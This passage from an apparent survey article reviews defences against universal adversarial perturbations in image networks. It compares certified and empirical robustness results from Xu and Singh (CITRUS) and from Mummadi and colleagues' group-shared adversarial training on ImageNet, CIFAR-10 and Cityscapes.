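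A verifier can prove almost none of this robustness. Xu and Singh report certified UAP accuracies of 0% for per-input adversarial training and 0.87% for universal adversarial training. A variant with a separate perturbation for each class reached 1.51%, while CITRUS reached 39.88%. However, the variant's ordinary accuracy was 94.91%, almost 32 points higher than that of CITRUS. As in the earlier comparison of defences, the low certified values may reflect loose bounds rather than weak networks.

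Mummadi and colleagues combine per-input and universal training by dividing each batch into groups and computing one perturbation per group. Larger groups give a tighter upper bound on the shared loss, provided that the attack finds near-optimal perturbations. Training takes about as long as per-input adversarial training. They measured robustness by the size of the smallest universal perturbation they found that caused 75% misclassification. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using groups of 32 raised this size from 8.4 to 15.0, on the same 0-to-255 scale, without reducing accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Another network reached 25.6 but lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy.

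Training against shared perturbations helped less on CIFAR-10. At the same accuracy on unperturbed inputs, networks trained with groups of 64 withstood perturbations only about 5 units larger than networks trained per input did, and groups of 8 gave little advantage.

Researchers have continued to study training against universal perturbations, for example in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025).

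### Protection against per-input attacks

Mummadi and colleagues measured the loss of per-input protection on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which a network labels every pixel. They compared two networks with similar accuracy on unperturbed images. They attacked each network, trying to make it output the labels of a different, fixed scene. The table shows the smallest successful perturbations they found.

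| Training | Per-input attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, per-input | 11 | 62.5 |
| Adversarial, shared by groups of five | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Sharing the perturbation during training raised the perturbation size needed for a universal attack by almost 80% and cut the size needed for a per-input attack by almost half. These sizes are upper limits on robustness, since a better attack might succeed with smaller perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that per-input attacks can erase features of a particular image, such as the edges of a window, whereas a universal attack has to add patterns that work on unknown images. Training on shared perturbations mainly protects against added patterns.

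Xu and Singh report no per-input certified accuracy for CITRUS. Their UAP results cannot replace it, because worst-case UAP accuracy can be high even when no image is locally robust. Their paper therefore does not show how much per-input protection CITRUS gives up for its gain in ordinary accuracy. They warn that training for universal perturbations could give users a false sense of security if attackers can tailor a perturbation to each input.
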